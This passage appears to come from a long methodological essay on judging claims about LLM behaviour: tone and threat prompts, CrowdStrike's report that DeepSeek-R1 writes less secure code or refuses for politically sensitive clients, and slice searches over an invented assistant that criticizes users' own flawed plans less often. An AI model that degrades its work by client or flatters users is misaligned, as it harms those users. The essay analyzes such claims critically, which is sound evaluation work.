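Later experiments show how little the first one established. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, repeated the 50-question test in February 2026 and added 570 questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark covering 57 subjects. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, used 570 MMLU questions again, with new prefixes of roughly equal length and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4o's accuracy in the four experiments was:

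| Tone | 50 questions, 2025 | 50 questions, 2026 | 570 questions | 570 questions, new prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% | 81.0% | 88.5% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 88.7% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 87.8% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 89.0% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% | 81.2% | 88.2% |

The gap between very rude and very polite prompts shrank from 4 points to 0.4 on the 50 questions and to 0.2 on the 570. With the new prefixes, very rude prompts did slightly worse than very polite ones. Very polite prompts were significantly worse than neutral ones in 2025 (p = 0.0024), a result that survived a Bonferroni correction, but significantly better in 2026 (p = 0.023). OpenAI may have changed the model behind the name between the two tests, in which case the 2025 finding held only for the earlier version.

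The reversal is even clearer for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. On the 50 questions, it scored 92% with very rude prompts and 84% with neutral ones. On the 570 questions, it scored 67.0% with very rude prompts and 70.9% with neutral ones.

This model gave practically the same answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar had to test for differences across questions instead of runs. Three tones did significantly worse than neutral after Holm's correction. Scores fell by 10.4 points with flattery, 6.7 with threats and 3.9 with very rude prompts. These are credible effects on questions of this kind. Polite prompts scored 2.1 points, or 12 questions, higher than neutral ones, but this difference was not significant.

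For the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers did vary, the study went back to using runs as the unit of its test. Polite prompts beat neutral ones by only 0.49 percentage points, about three questions out of 570, and the difference was significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.0487). If the test had counted questions, three answers that all changed the same way would have given a p-value of 0.25. A difference of three questions was therefore significant in one model while a difference of 12 was not in another, mainly because one test counted runs and the other counted questions.

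The same paper reports a significant effect of tone in 39 of the 57 subjects, with the false discovery rate held at 5%. Each subject had only ten questions, which Dobariya and Kumar acknowledge is a weak basis for conclusions. In the most sensitive subjects, the best and worst of the seven tones were 18 to 23 points apart, or about two questions, and picking the best and worst of seven exaggerates any gap.

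Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used the better unit of analysis, the question, from the start. They asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout 1,446 questions from six subjects in three tones, and averaged ten runs for each question before comparing the tones. Of the 54 comparisons within subjects, four were significant at the 0.05 level, and chance alone would produce about 2.7. None of the four favored rudeness. Cai and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and none of the four would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, since the smallest p-value is about 0.007 and the threshold for 54 tests is 0.0009.

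Pooling the subjects gives one firmer result: Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points higher on the 1,015 humanities questions with neutral prompts than with very rude ones. The p-value of about 0.0015 is significant after correcting for the 18 pooled comparisons (threshold 0.0028), but not for all 72 in the paper (0.0007). Across the three models, neutral or very polite prompts beat very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and lost in five. These comparisons share many of the same answers, so they are weaker evidence than 36 independent ones. They suggest that rudeness lowers some models' scores by about a point, the opposite of the 2025 finding.

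### Is it the rudeness?

Even a significant difference between a rude prompt and a polite one may have nothing to do with tone, because the prompts can also give different instructions. In the experiment with new prefixes, the rude prompt told the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer immediately, while the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully. GPT-4o wrote an average of 223 tokens after the rude prompt and 277 after the polite one, a difference these instructions would produce in any tone. The neutral prefix asked for a single letter, although the system prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Kumar and Dobariya removed one confounder by matching the prefixes for length, but the instructions still differed.

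More questions, more runs or a stricter threshold won't reduce this kind of confounding. The difference between the two prompts is real, so it passes statistical tests, but the researcher attributes it to the wrong cause.

A name like "rudeness" also covers many phrases, and testing one reveals little about the others. Cai and colleagues illustrate each of their two non-neutral tones with a single sentence. If they used only those sentences, they had more than a thousand questions but only one example of rudeness. To generalize about rude prompts, a researcher needs many rude sentences and has to count each one as a single observation. Including several neutral rewordings would also help, by showing how much accuracy changes when the words change but the tone does not.

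The widest study has more variety but a similar problem. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 responses from five models to 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. Each language had 100 prompts at each of five politeness levels. The best level differed by language and model. In English, GPT-4o Mini did best with plain commands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with friendly requests and Llama 3 with blunt challenges. In Spanish, all five models scored highest with blunt challenges.

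The agreement among five models is weaker evidence that bluntness works in Spanish than it appears, because all five answered the same 100 blunt prompts. If those prompts also had easier topics, for example, that would have raised all five scores.

Tone can also change the scores without changing the quality of the answers. The scores average eight automatic measures, including readability and how closely each sentence relates to the next. If a blunt prompt leads a model to write shorter sentences, readability goes up even when the answer is no better. Two of the measures, a readability formula and a grammar classifier, were designed for English, which may partly explain the lower Hindi scores.

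### Tips, threats and single questions

Some users believe that models work harder for a tip or under a threat, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when threatened. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton business school, tested eight additions to the prompt, including a promise of a trillion dollars and a threat to kick a puppy. Five models answered 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each model answered every question 25 times with each version of the prompt.

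Testing eight additions against the plain prompt on five models gives 40 comparisons per benchmark, and about two of them would be significant by chance. The researchers found five significant differences on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. Four of the five on GPQA were for Gemini 2.0 Flash. That model may be sensitive to wording, but all eight of its comparisons share one baseline, so a single unlucky baseline could also make several of them significant at once. The p-value they quote for that model, for the sentence "This is very important to my career!", is 0.002, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00125 for 40 tests.

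Their confidence intervals seem to use a better unit of analysis than those in the first study of rudeness. The interval for that comparison runs from 1.4 to 6.5 points, which implies a standard error of 1.3 points. If all 4,950 answers per prompt had been treated as independent, the standard error could not have exceeded 1.0, so the calculation probably accounted for the similarity among the 25 answers to each question. The intervals are also narrow enough to make the negative finding informative, because the study would probably have detected an average gain of, for example, ten points on GPQA.

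The largest differences have causes other than tips or threats. Adding an email that warned the model it would be shut down if it failed lowered the accuracy of the two Gemini models, because they sometimes replied to the email and ignored the question. Adding a long story in which the model needs money for its mother's cancer treatment raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro by almost 10 points. That story also describes the model as an expert and tells it to accomplish the task fully, so the gain may have little to do with the mother or the money.

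Meincke and colleagues also report that the additions changed accuracy on single questions by up to 36 points in one direction and 35 in the other, though average accuracy barely changed. If real, this would be a striking case of deviations that cancel out. Their summary does not mention a correction for multiple comparisons, but a short calculation shows that these changes could not remain statistically significant after one.

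With 25 answers per prompt, a swing of 36 points is a difference of nine correct answers. The lowest p-value for that difference is 0.0016, which occurs when one prompt gets no answers right and the other gets nine. Correcting for the 198 GPQA questions requires a p-value below 0.00025, and correcting for the 100 engineering questions requires one below 0.0005, even with only one model and one addition. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the standard error of the difference is 14 points, so the largest swing among 50 such questions would be about 32 points if the additions had no effect. Swings of 36 points are therefore roughly what noise produces. Running the plain prompt for another 25 trials and comparing the two sets of results would have shown this directly.

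Prompt wording can still have real effects on single questions, and an earlier report by the same group has better evidence for them. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran each of the 198 GPQA questions 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions differed by up to 60 points, in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole set.

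They describe the ten largest differences in each direction as "highly significant (p < 0.01) and uncorrected". That threshold alone is weak, since about two of 198 questions would reach it by chance. But with 100 answers per version, the standard error of the difference is at most about 7 points, so a swing of 60 points is more than eight standard errors and would remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. The only reservation is that the temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks its words, was zero. At that setting, answers differ for incidental technical reasons, so 100 runs may contain fewer than 100 independent observations.

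So GPT-4o did respond to the wording on some questions, but the average over all questions hid this because the wording helped on some and hurt on others, and nobody could predict which. Politeness may not be the cause, since two equally polite versions of a question might differ just as much. An evaluator could check this by running several polite and several commanding sentences on the questions where the wording made the largest difference. If politeness matters, the polite sentences should produce similar results.

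### Insecure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) makes a claim with higher stakes. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in finding threats, but its experiment was large. It ran DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks, without using DeepSeek's app. The system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", sometimes followed by a client and a place or group, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike collected five responses per task for each of 121 such wordings, or 30,250 in all. An LLM judge scored the security of the code from 1 to 5.

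DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the client was described as "an industrial control system based in Tibet". CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%. It also reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) led to significantly less secure code. It doesn't name the test, give any p-values or mention a correction for multiple comparisons.

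Fifty tasks with five responses each make 250 responses per wording, and 27.2% is exactly 68 of 250. If both rates rest on 250 independent responses, the 8.2-point difference is 2.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.03). With 120 wordings to compare with the plain prompt, the Bonferroni threshold is p = 0.0004, or about 3.5 standard errors. If the 19% comes from many more responses and is therefore nearly exact, the difference rises to about three standard errors, which is still below the threshold.

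The published wording may also be the one with the most extreme result of the 120. If none of the wordings had any effect, the highest rate would typically be about 25%. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gives the rate for one very specific scenario and not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings.

CrowdStrike's own data probably allow a much stronger test. Its table lists 25 clients (counting "none") and nine places or groups (also counting "none"). All combinations would make 225 wordings, not 121. But 13 of the clients are specific companies and organizations, such as CrowdStrike itself. If these appeared only on their own and the other 12 clients appeared with every place or group, the total is 12 × 9 + 13 = 121. In that case each political phrase appears in 12 wordings, and an evaluator can pool them:

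| Comparison | Responses per rate | Tests | Increase that would pass Bonferroni half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full wording against the plain prompt | 250 | 120 | about 14 points |
| One phrase against no phrase, over all 12 clients | 3,000 | 8 | about 3 points |

If mentioning Tibet raised the rate by 8 points for every client, the pooled difference would be more than seven standard errors. CrowdStrike may have run a pooled test, since it reports significance for phrases as well as for full wordings, but readers can't tell without the pooled rates.

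Pooling would also separate the effect of mentioning Tibet from that of mentioning an industrial control system, since CrowdStrike's published comparison changes both at once. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a news report on an earlier account of the research, gives a flawed-code rate of 22.8% for an industrial control system with no mention of Tibet. If the figures come from the same experiment, Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points, about one standard error.

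The same article gives a rate of 42.1% for code written for Islamic State. If this rate is also based on 250 responses, it is 4.7 standard errors above 22.8% and would remain significant after the correction. But Islamic State is also a sensitive topic outside China, and a model might write worse code for any client that its training text describes as dangerous.

### Refusals and the judge

DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, and CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it counted refusals. If it left them out, the remaining tasks could be harder on average. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with vulnerable code in 10% of responses, and half are hard, with 28%. The overall rate is 19%. If the model refuses 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, it refuses 45% overall, and the rate among the remaining responses is (0.2 × 10% + 0.9 × 28%) / 1.1 = 24.7%. That is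 almost six points higher, although the model writes each program as securely as before. Comparing rates task by task would avoid this.

The LLM judge is another source of error. A person at CrowdStrike scored 85 randomly chosen responses, and the judge agreed with 91% of these verdicts on whether the code was vulnerable. If the judge mislabeled 9% of vulnerable responses and 9% of non-vulnerable ones for every wording, true rates of 12.2% and 22.2% would be measured as 19% and 27.2%, which would shrink the gap from 10 percentage points to 8.2.

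Like any LLM judge, this one may make more mistakes for some prompt wordings than for others. Code for a Uyghur organization may contain the organization's name, and CrowdStrike doesn't state whether it hid such clues from the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 9% of secure programs in general but 19% of those that mentioned Tibet, the measured gap would be about as large as the one CrowdStrike reported, even if the code were equally secure. The 85 human labels can't rule this out, because they average less than one per wording. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in false alarms, a person would have to score about 185 secure programs of each kind.

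CrowdStrike could check the judge more easily with data it already has. It sent the same prompts to several Western models and scored their code with the same judge. If the word "Tibet" skews the judge's scores, it should raise the measured rate for those models too, but CrowdStrike published only their baseline rates. It also reports that a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 showed similar and often stronger biases, but that test used the same tasks and judge, so their flaws affect this result too.

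The prompts in CrowdStrike's second example differ in even more ways. CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community, using several of the triggers at once. The resulting apps left the administrator's page open to anyone, while a website for a football fan club had only milder flaws. A fan club differs from a Uyghur community site in more than politics, and CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of repetitions.

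### The attempt to replicate it

The forum post *gersonkroiz's shortform* describes an unsuccessful independent replication. It tested two of the prominent triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five responses to each. An LLM judge scored the code from 1 to 5, and the scores showed no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control. The judge's answers to simpler yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was vulnerable to a particular attack, showed no difference either.

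This replication is weak evidence against the claim. With 100 responses per trigger, the standard error of a difference is about 6 points, so an experiment of this size would detect an increase of 8.2 points only about 28% of the time. According to the post, CrowdStrike also left out many details of its design, and the replicators had no background in security.

A larger replication should add tasks before it adds responses per task. The effect of a phrase probably differs between tasks, since a mention of Tibet might matter for a payment system but not for a sorting function. If the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the average effect over 50 tasks has a standard error of at least 20/√50 = 2.8 points, however many responses the evaluator collects for each task. With 500 tasks, the minimum is 0.9 points. For the same total number of responses, 500 tasks with one response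 each therefore give a more precise estimate of the average effect than 50 tasks with ten each.

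## Can a search show that no structure is left?

The small replication of CrowdStrike's experiment found no difference between the triggers and the control, but it would probably have missed a real one. Any search that finds nothing has this problem to some degree. The conclusions an evaluator can draw depend on which slices the search covered and how large a deviation had to be for the search to detect it.

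No prediction can be right in every conceivable slice. For example, the 200 conversations in which the invented assistant failed to criticize a flawed plan have a mean residual of −80 points. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to exactly the cases it gets wrong. Such a set is useless as a slice, because nobody can tell which conversations belong to it before seeing the replies. A finding of no remaining structure therefore applies only to a chosen class of slices, such as those defined by up to three conditions on 100 listed features.

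The class also can't include features that nobody recorded. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) notes that no method can guarantee a predictor's accuracy across groups when the data don't contain the true group memberships. If the log doesn't record who wrote each plan, a clean search doesn't show whether the AI's behavior depends on authorship.

### Right on average in every slice

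Fairness research has precise terms for a prediction that passes such a search. Here the prediction is the probability that the assistant will criticize a plan, while in fairness research it might be the probability that a person will repay a loan.

A prediction is multiaccurate for a class of slices if, for every slice in the class, the mean residual times the slice's share of all cases is between −α and α. The evaluator chooses α as a tolerance; it is not a significance level. Users' own plans made up 20% of the log and had a mean residual of −30 points, so the product is 0.2 × −30 = −6 points. The flat prediction of 80% therefore fails at a tolerance of 5 points. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) describe the same condition as residuals being nearly uncorrelated with every test in the class.

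Multiplying by the share means that a small slice can meet the condition despite a large mean residual. If the assistant never criticized the plans of one user group that accounts for 1% of conversations, the product would be only −0.8 points. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) instead limits the mean residual itself, but only in slices above a minimum size.

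Multicalibration requires predicted and observed rates to match at each predicted level within a slice. Suppose the evaluator predicts criticism for 90% of plans with a serious flaw and 60% of plans with a minor one. Of the 200 plans that users wrote themselves, 100 have a serious flaw and 100 have a minor one, and the assistant criticizes 75 of each. The slice passes the multiaccuracy test because its predicted and observed rates are both 75%. But the residual is −15 points where the prediction was 90% and +15 where it was 60%, because the assistant ignores the seriousness of the flaw when the user wrote the plan. The multicalibration error adds the absolute values of these residuals, each weighted by its group's 10% share of all plans, which gives 0.1 × 15 + 0.1 × 15 = 3 points. If the evaluator predicts the same rate for every plan, such as 80%, the two conditions are the same.

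An evaluator can also require multiaccuracy in every slice plus calibration over all cases together. Calibration means that among cases where the prediction is 90%, the assistant criticizes about 90% of the time. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a multiaccurate prediction that is worthless for guessing the outcome, even though one simple rule in the class guesses correctly 75% of the time. If a multiaccurate prediction is also calibrated, guessing from it must do about as well as the best rule in the class. Any search for slices should therefore also check calibration by grouping cases by predicted level, which takes little compute.

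### The cost in data

How many conversations does it take to measure the rates in a whole class of slices? Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that holds for any true rate. The chance that a rate measured on n independent cases misses the true rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep the total chance of a miss in M slices below δ, the evaluator allows each slice a chance of δ/M, as in the Bonferroni correction. Solving for n gives

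n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

The table uses ε = 5 points and δ = 5%, and assumes that a computer can check a million slices per second.

| Slices measured at once | Conversations needed in each slice | Time to check every slice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | instant |
| 200 (one condition) | 1,800 | instant |
| 20,000 (up to two) | 2,720 | 0.02 seconds |
| 1,313,600 (up to three) | 3,560 | 1.3 seconds |
| 5 × 10⁴⁷ (any number) | 22,710 | about 10³⁴ years |

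The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of slices, so doubling the slices adds about 139 conversations. The figures are cautious, since about 250 conversations would usually be enough to measure one slice to within 5 points when the rate is near 80%.

The total log has to be larger. For slices defined by three conditions, it needs about 28,500 conversations if each condition holds in half of them, and about 3.6 million if each holds in a tenth of them.

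Multiaccuracy avoids this problem by multiplying each slice's error by the slice's share of the log. That product is an average over the entire log, with every conversation outside the slice counted as zero. For the flat prediction of 80%, about 22,710 conversations in total are enough to estimate it to within 5 points for all 5 × 10⁴⁷ slices. However, multiplying by the share also makes multiaccuracy lenient toward small slices.

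Building a prediction that satisfies these conditions takes more data than checking a fixed one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) finds that the data needed for calibration over all cases grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as much data. For multicalibration with a large class G, Lu and colleagues find that the requirement grows as log|G|/ε² + 1/ε³. For multiaccuracy plus overall calibration, they prove that the second term is only 1/ε^2.5. These formulas leave out constants and slowly growing factors, so they don't give the number of conversations needed in a particular log.

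### The cost in computation

The last row of the table shows that an exhaustive search can need little data but too much computation. A log of 22,710 conversations is easy to collect, but no computer can check 5 × 10⁴⁷ slices one by one. The evaluator would need a shortcut that finds a deviating slice without checking them all, and there is good reason to think no shortcut works in general.

The reason comes from a problem in learning theory called weak agnostic learning. A learner receives labeled examples and a class of yes/no rules. If some rule in the class is noticeably correlated with the labels, the learner must return a rule that is also correlated with them, though perhaps less strongly. "Agnostic" means no rule has to fit the labels perfectly, and "weak" means the learner only has to beat guessing by some margin.

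The evaluator turns the search for a slice into this problem by using the residuals as labels. In the invented log, each critical reply has the label +0.2 and each uncritical one −0.8. The rule "someone else wrote the plan" scores +1 where it holds and −1 where it doesn't. The average of score times label is 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12, twice the 6 points by which the slice failed the multiaccuracy test. Any slice with a large enough deviation likewise gives a rule that is correlated with the residuals, so a good weak agnostic learner would detect that such a slice exists.

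The reverse also holds. Suppose we had a fast method for building multicalibrated predictions. Whenever some slice of yes/no data is correlated with the labels, the method must produce a prediction that is right in that slice, so the prediction can't be 50% everywhere. Guessing "yes" wherever it is above 50% then beats chance, which solves the learning problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used these two arguments to prove that learning a multicalibrated prediction and weak agnostic learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Kearns and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for checking whether a classifier treats some subgroup differently.

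Multiaccuracy alone doesn't fully support the reverse argument. Casacuberta and colleagues show that multiaccuracy yields a better-than-chance guess only if some rule in the class is right more than 75% of the time.

Slices are lists of conditions joined by "and", and weak agnostic learning is believed to be hard even for these. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that for some classes the running time must grow as a power of the number of slices, while the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of that number.

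The choice of calibration condition can decide whether data or computation limits the evaluator. In *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) study predictions over many possible outcomes. If the evaluator predicts probabilities for ten kinds of reply (criticism, praise, refusal and so on) in steps of 10%, there are 92,378 possible predictions, and full calibration requires each to be right. The data needed to check this grow exponentially with the number of kinds. An existing weaker condition needs a manageable amount of data, but checking it is computationally as hard as a form of agnostic learning. They propose another condition that needs manageable amounts of both data and computation, as long as the tolerance isn't too small.

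### An even number of features

An extreme example shows how much structure a thorough search can miss. Suppose that each of 100 yes/no features is present in half of all conversations, independently of the others. The assistant criticizes a plan exactly when an even number of 50 secretly chosen features are present. It criticizes half of all plans, so an evaluator who predicts a 50% chance of criticism for every plan has a mean residual of zero.

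Every slice defined by up to 49 features, including any split on one, two or three, has a true rate of exactly 50%, because it leaves at least one of the 50 secret features unfixed. That feature is as likely to be present as absent, and its presence changes whether the count of secret features is even or odd, so half of the conversations in the slice have an even count. A prediction of 50% is therefore perfectly multiaccurate and multicalibrated for all of these slices, even though a forecaster who knew the 50 features could predict every conversation correctly.

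A slice that fixes all 50 secret features would reveal the pattern, but it would contain only about one conversation in 10¹⁵. The evaluator could instead slice conversations by whether an even or odd number of features from a set is present, and repeat this for each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sets. By Hoeffding's formula, about 14,600 conversations are enough to measure the rates in all of these slices to within 5 points. The right set would stand out because one of its two slices would have a rate of 100% and the other 0%.

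The hard part is finding it, because a nearly correct guess looks no better than a bad one. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), a learner can't use correlations to see which guessed features are right unless the whole set is right. Beam search and decision trees rely on partly correct guesses scoring better than wrong ones, which doesn't happen here. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that any method that sees the data only through averages needs roughly 2ᵈτ² queries, where d is the number of features and τ is the error of each average. With 100 features and an error of 0.05, that is about 3 × 10²⁷ queries.

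The individual conversations contain information that these averages lose. Each conversation gives one equation for whether the number of secret features present is even or odd. About 110 conversations almost always determine the 50 features, and a computer can solve the equations in well under a second. So a search that finds nothing in any slice doesn't show that no method could find the pattern.

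This solution fails when the behavior is noisy. If the assistant departs from its rule in 20% of replies, a fifth of the equations are false, and the chance that 100 of them are all true is about 2 in 10 billion. With 200 features and 200 equations, the chance is about 4 in 10²⁰. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) describes the noisy problem as one of the longest-standing challenges in learning theory, and some cryptography relies on its difficulty. The paper also shows that even estimating how many features are involved is as hard as identifying them. However, *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives a fast method for noisy data when the secret features all lie within a small known group, including cases where averages alone would take too many queries.

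Real assistants probably don't count features in this way, and the tone-and-topic example is a more plausible version with only two features. A search that is hard in the worst case can also be easy on some logs. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search a dataset on crime in different communities, with groups defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes, and it worked well. But when such a heuristic finds nothing, some slice in the class may still deviate.

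### Repairing the prediction until nothing is found

An evaluator can use each deviation to improve the prediction and then search again. The simplest algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe works like this:

1. Start with any prediction, such as 80% for every conversation.
2. Find a slice in the class, above the minimum size, whose mean residual is larger than the tolerance.
3. Add that mean residual to the prediction for every conversation in the slice, keeping the result between 0% and 100%.
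4. Repeat until no such slice is left.

In the invented log, the first step lowers the prediction for users' own plans from 80% to 50%, and the next raises it for all others to 87.5%. When slices overlap, correcting one can introduce an error in another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends.

The process ends because every correction reduces the mean squared error by at least a minimum amount. If a slice has mean residual r, adding r to its predictions changes each squared error from (residual)² to (residual − r)². The reduction is 2r × residual − r², which averages 2r² − r² = r² over the slice. Over the whole log, the mean squared error falls by the slice's share of the log times r². The two corrections above reduce it from 0.16 to 0.1375, the variance that remained within slices after the split by authorship.

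If the minimum share is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, each correction reduces the error by at least 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025. Since the error can't fall below zero, there can be at most 0.16/0.00025 = 640 corrections, regardless of the number of slices in the class. This limit assumes that the evaluator measures the residuals exactly. With a finite log, the tolerance has to be large enough to cover the noise.

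For multicalibration, the algorithm corrects a slice only within one predicted level. The corrections can then be much smaller, and the limit on their number grows with 1/α⁴ instead of 1/α². The predicted levels also change after every correction, so earlier results determine what the algorithm checks next, which is the danger of reusing held-out data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues handle this much as Thresholdout does, by revealing a measured rate only when the current prediction is clearly wrong.

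The second step of the algorithm is the only hard one. A weak agnostic learner can perform it, and the learner doesn't have to return a slice from the class, because any rule correlated with the residuals can improve the prediction. But if the learner misses a deviating slice, the algorithm stops too early. For the assistant that counts features, a search of slices with up to three conditions would stop immediately with a mean squared error of 0.25, although a perfect prediction exists.

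### Twelve clips

Most real searches that find nothing are limited by data rather than computation. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) audited a rebuilt version of MTikGuard, a published program that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children, to see whether its error rates depended on the video's language. They counted a gap as real only if it was at least 5 points and remained significant in Fisher's exact test (a test for small counts) after Holm's correction over all pairs of language groups.

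The test set had 790 clips, but only the 200 safe ones could produce a false alarm. Of these, 142 were Vietnamese, 46 were English and 12 had no language the software could confidently identify. The program wrongly flagged two of the 12 unidentified clips (16.7%) and four of the 46 English clips (8.7%). This 8-point gap was the largest between any two groups and easily met the size criterion, but its p-value was 0.59.

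A simulation put the power of this comparison, its chance of detecting a real gap of the measured size, at about 11%. That figure adds little to the p-value, since both come from the same measured gap. Subasi and Chudziak also calculated that the test would reach 80% power only if the true gap were 36 to 41 points, which is more informative because it shows what the audit could have ruled out. A 95% interval for the gap, calculated from their intervals for the two rates, runs from about −9 to +37 points. The audit therefore found no evidence of a difference between these groups, but it also provides very little evidence that there is none. Reaching 80% power for a gap of 8 points would take about 270 safe clips in each group, even without a correction.

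Subasi and Chudziak found clearer differences at an earlier stage of the program, where they could use all 790 clips. The program reads only the first 64 word pieces of the speech and on-screen text. A typical Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text and a typical English clip 76.2%, a difference that was still narrowly significant after correction (p = 0.042). They don't claim that cutting the text changes any decisions, because they didn't retrain the program with a higher limit. The finding still makes it harder to interpret the lack of a difference in error rates as a sign of equal treatment.

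An evaluator of the invented assistant can turn a null result into a positive claim by stating how large a deviation the data rule out. Suppose each of the 1.3 million slices holds at least 3,560 conversations, and the largest measured deviation is 3 points, about what chance alone would produce. With 95% confidence, every measured rate is within 5 points of the true one, so no slice's true rate in the class deviates by more than 8 points. With 200 conversations per slice, the margin by the same formula is 21 points, so the evaluator could not rule out a 20-point deviation even if every measured rate were exactly 80%.

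## When does a confirmed split change what we say about an AI system's goals?

Suppose the evaluator sends the assistant new flawed plans, and it again goes easy on those that users claim as their own. The deviation is now confirmed, and the evaluator can describe the assistant in at least four ways:

- **Keep the goal and call the deviation error.** It tries to give honest feedback and fails in a fifth of cases.
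- **Add an exception.** It tries to give honest feedback, but often holds back when the user wrote the plan.
- **Replace the goal.** It tries to be useful without upsetting the user.
- **Drop the goal.** It criticizes 50% of flawed plans when the message claims authorship and 87.5% otherwise.

The exception and the bare list of triggers give the same numbers for plans, but only a goal predicts what the assistant will do with an essay or a piece of code.

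### Simplicity against noise

The argument for tolerating some error goes back to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots, all made by a process that alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, but with different amounts of random noise. He counts a pattern in a frame as real if some description of the frame is shorter than a list of every dot. For a frame with little noise, "black and white bars, except for these dots" is much shorter. In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that mentioning the bars saves nothing.

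He then imagined two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and budgets for many errors. Brown has found some order in Jones's errors, so he uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that what Jones treats as noise is really pattern. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his system is easy to calculate and he can place more bets. Dennett thought there might be no ground for calling either of them wrong. The choice between their patterns depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort one can put into predicting.

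An evaluator with a confirmed slice is in Brown's position. A developer who only needs to predict how many plans the assistant will criticize next month can side with Jones, as long as the mix of users stays the same. But Jones's simple prediction is 30 points off for users who bring their own plans, so someone responsible for those users can't rely on it.

Dennett was writing about human beliefs and desires, but the positions he discussed correspond roughly to the evaluator's options. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are structures in the brain, and that the pattern exists there in pure form before errors of performance and observation obscure it. On that view, whether leniency is an error depends on what is inside the system. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so superior that people would stop talking about beliefs, which is close to describing an AI system by its triggers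 instead of its goals. Dennett replied that a lower-level description will always predict more of the noise but may be too cumbersome to use.

Dennett also disagreed with Donald Davidson, who compared two successful interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thought that rival interpretations could make different predictions, each correct some of the time, with no deeper fact to settle which interpretation was right. This is plausible when there is no pattern in which predictions are correct. A confirmed slice is such a pattern, so it gives Brown a real advantage, and the remaining question is whether that advantage justifies the extra complexity.

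### What an exception costs

Description length measures both sides of that trade in bits. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, connects Dennett's patterns to the total number of bits needed to state a model and then record the data with its help. His example is the string 0110111001101110. In a simplified count, "repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits to state and 10 to correct, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 + 2 = 10, and writing out the string takes 16, so he prefers the 10-bit model. But the string is exactly 01101110 repeated twice, which takes 8 bits and needs no corrections. The method can only choose among descriptions someone has thought of, including descriptions of a system's goals.

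For the assistant's log, recording an outcome that had probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If the prediction is 80% throughout, each critical reply costs 0.32 bits and each uncritical one 2.32. With the split, each reply about a user's own plan costs 1 bit, and the others cost 0.19 or 3 bits. The totals, leaving out the cost of stating the goal and its first rate, are:

| Description | Stating the exception | Recording the replies | Total |
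|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply listed | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
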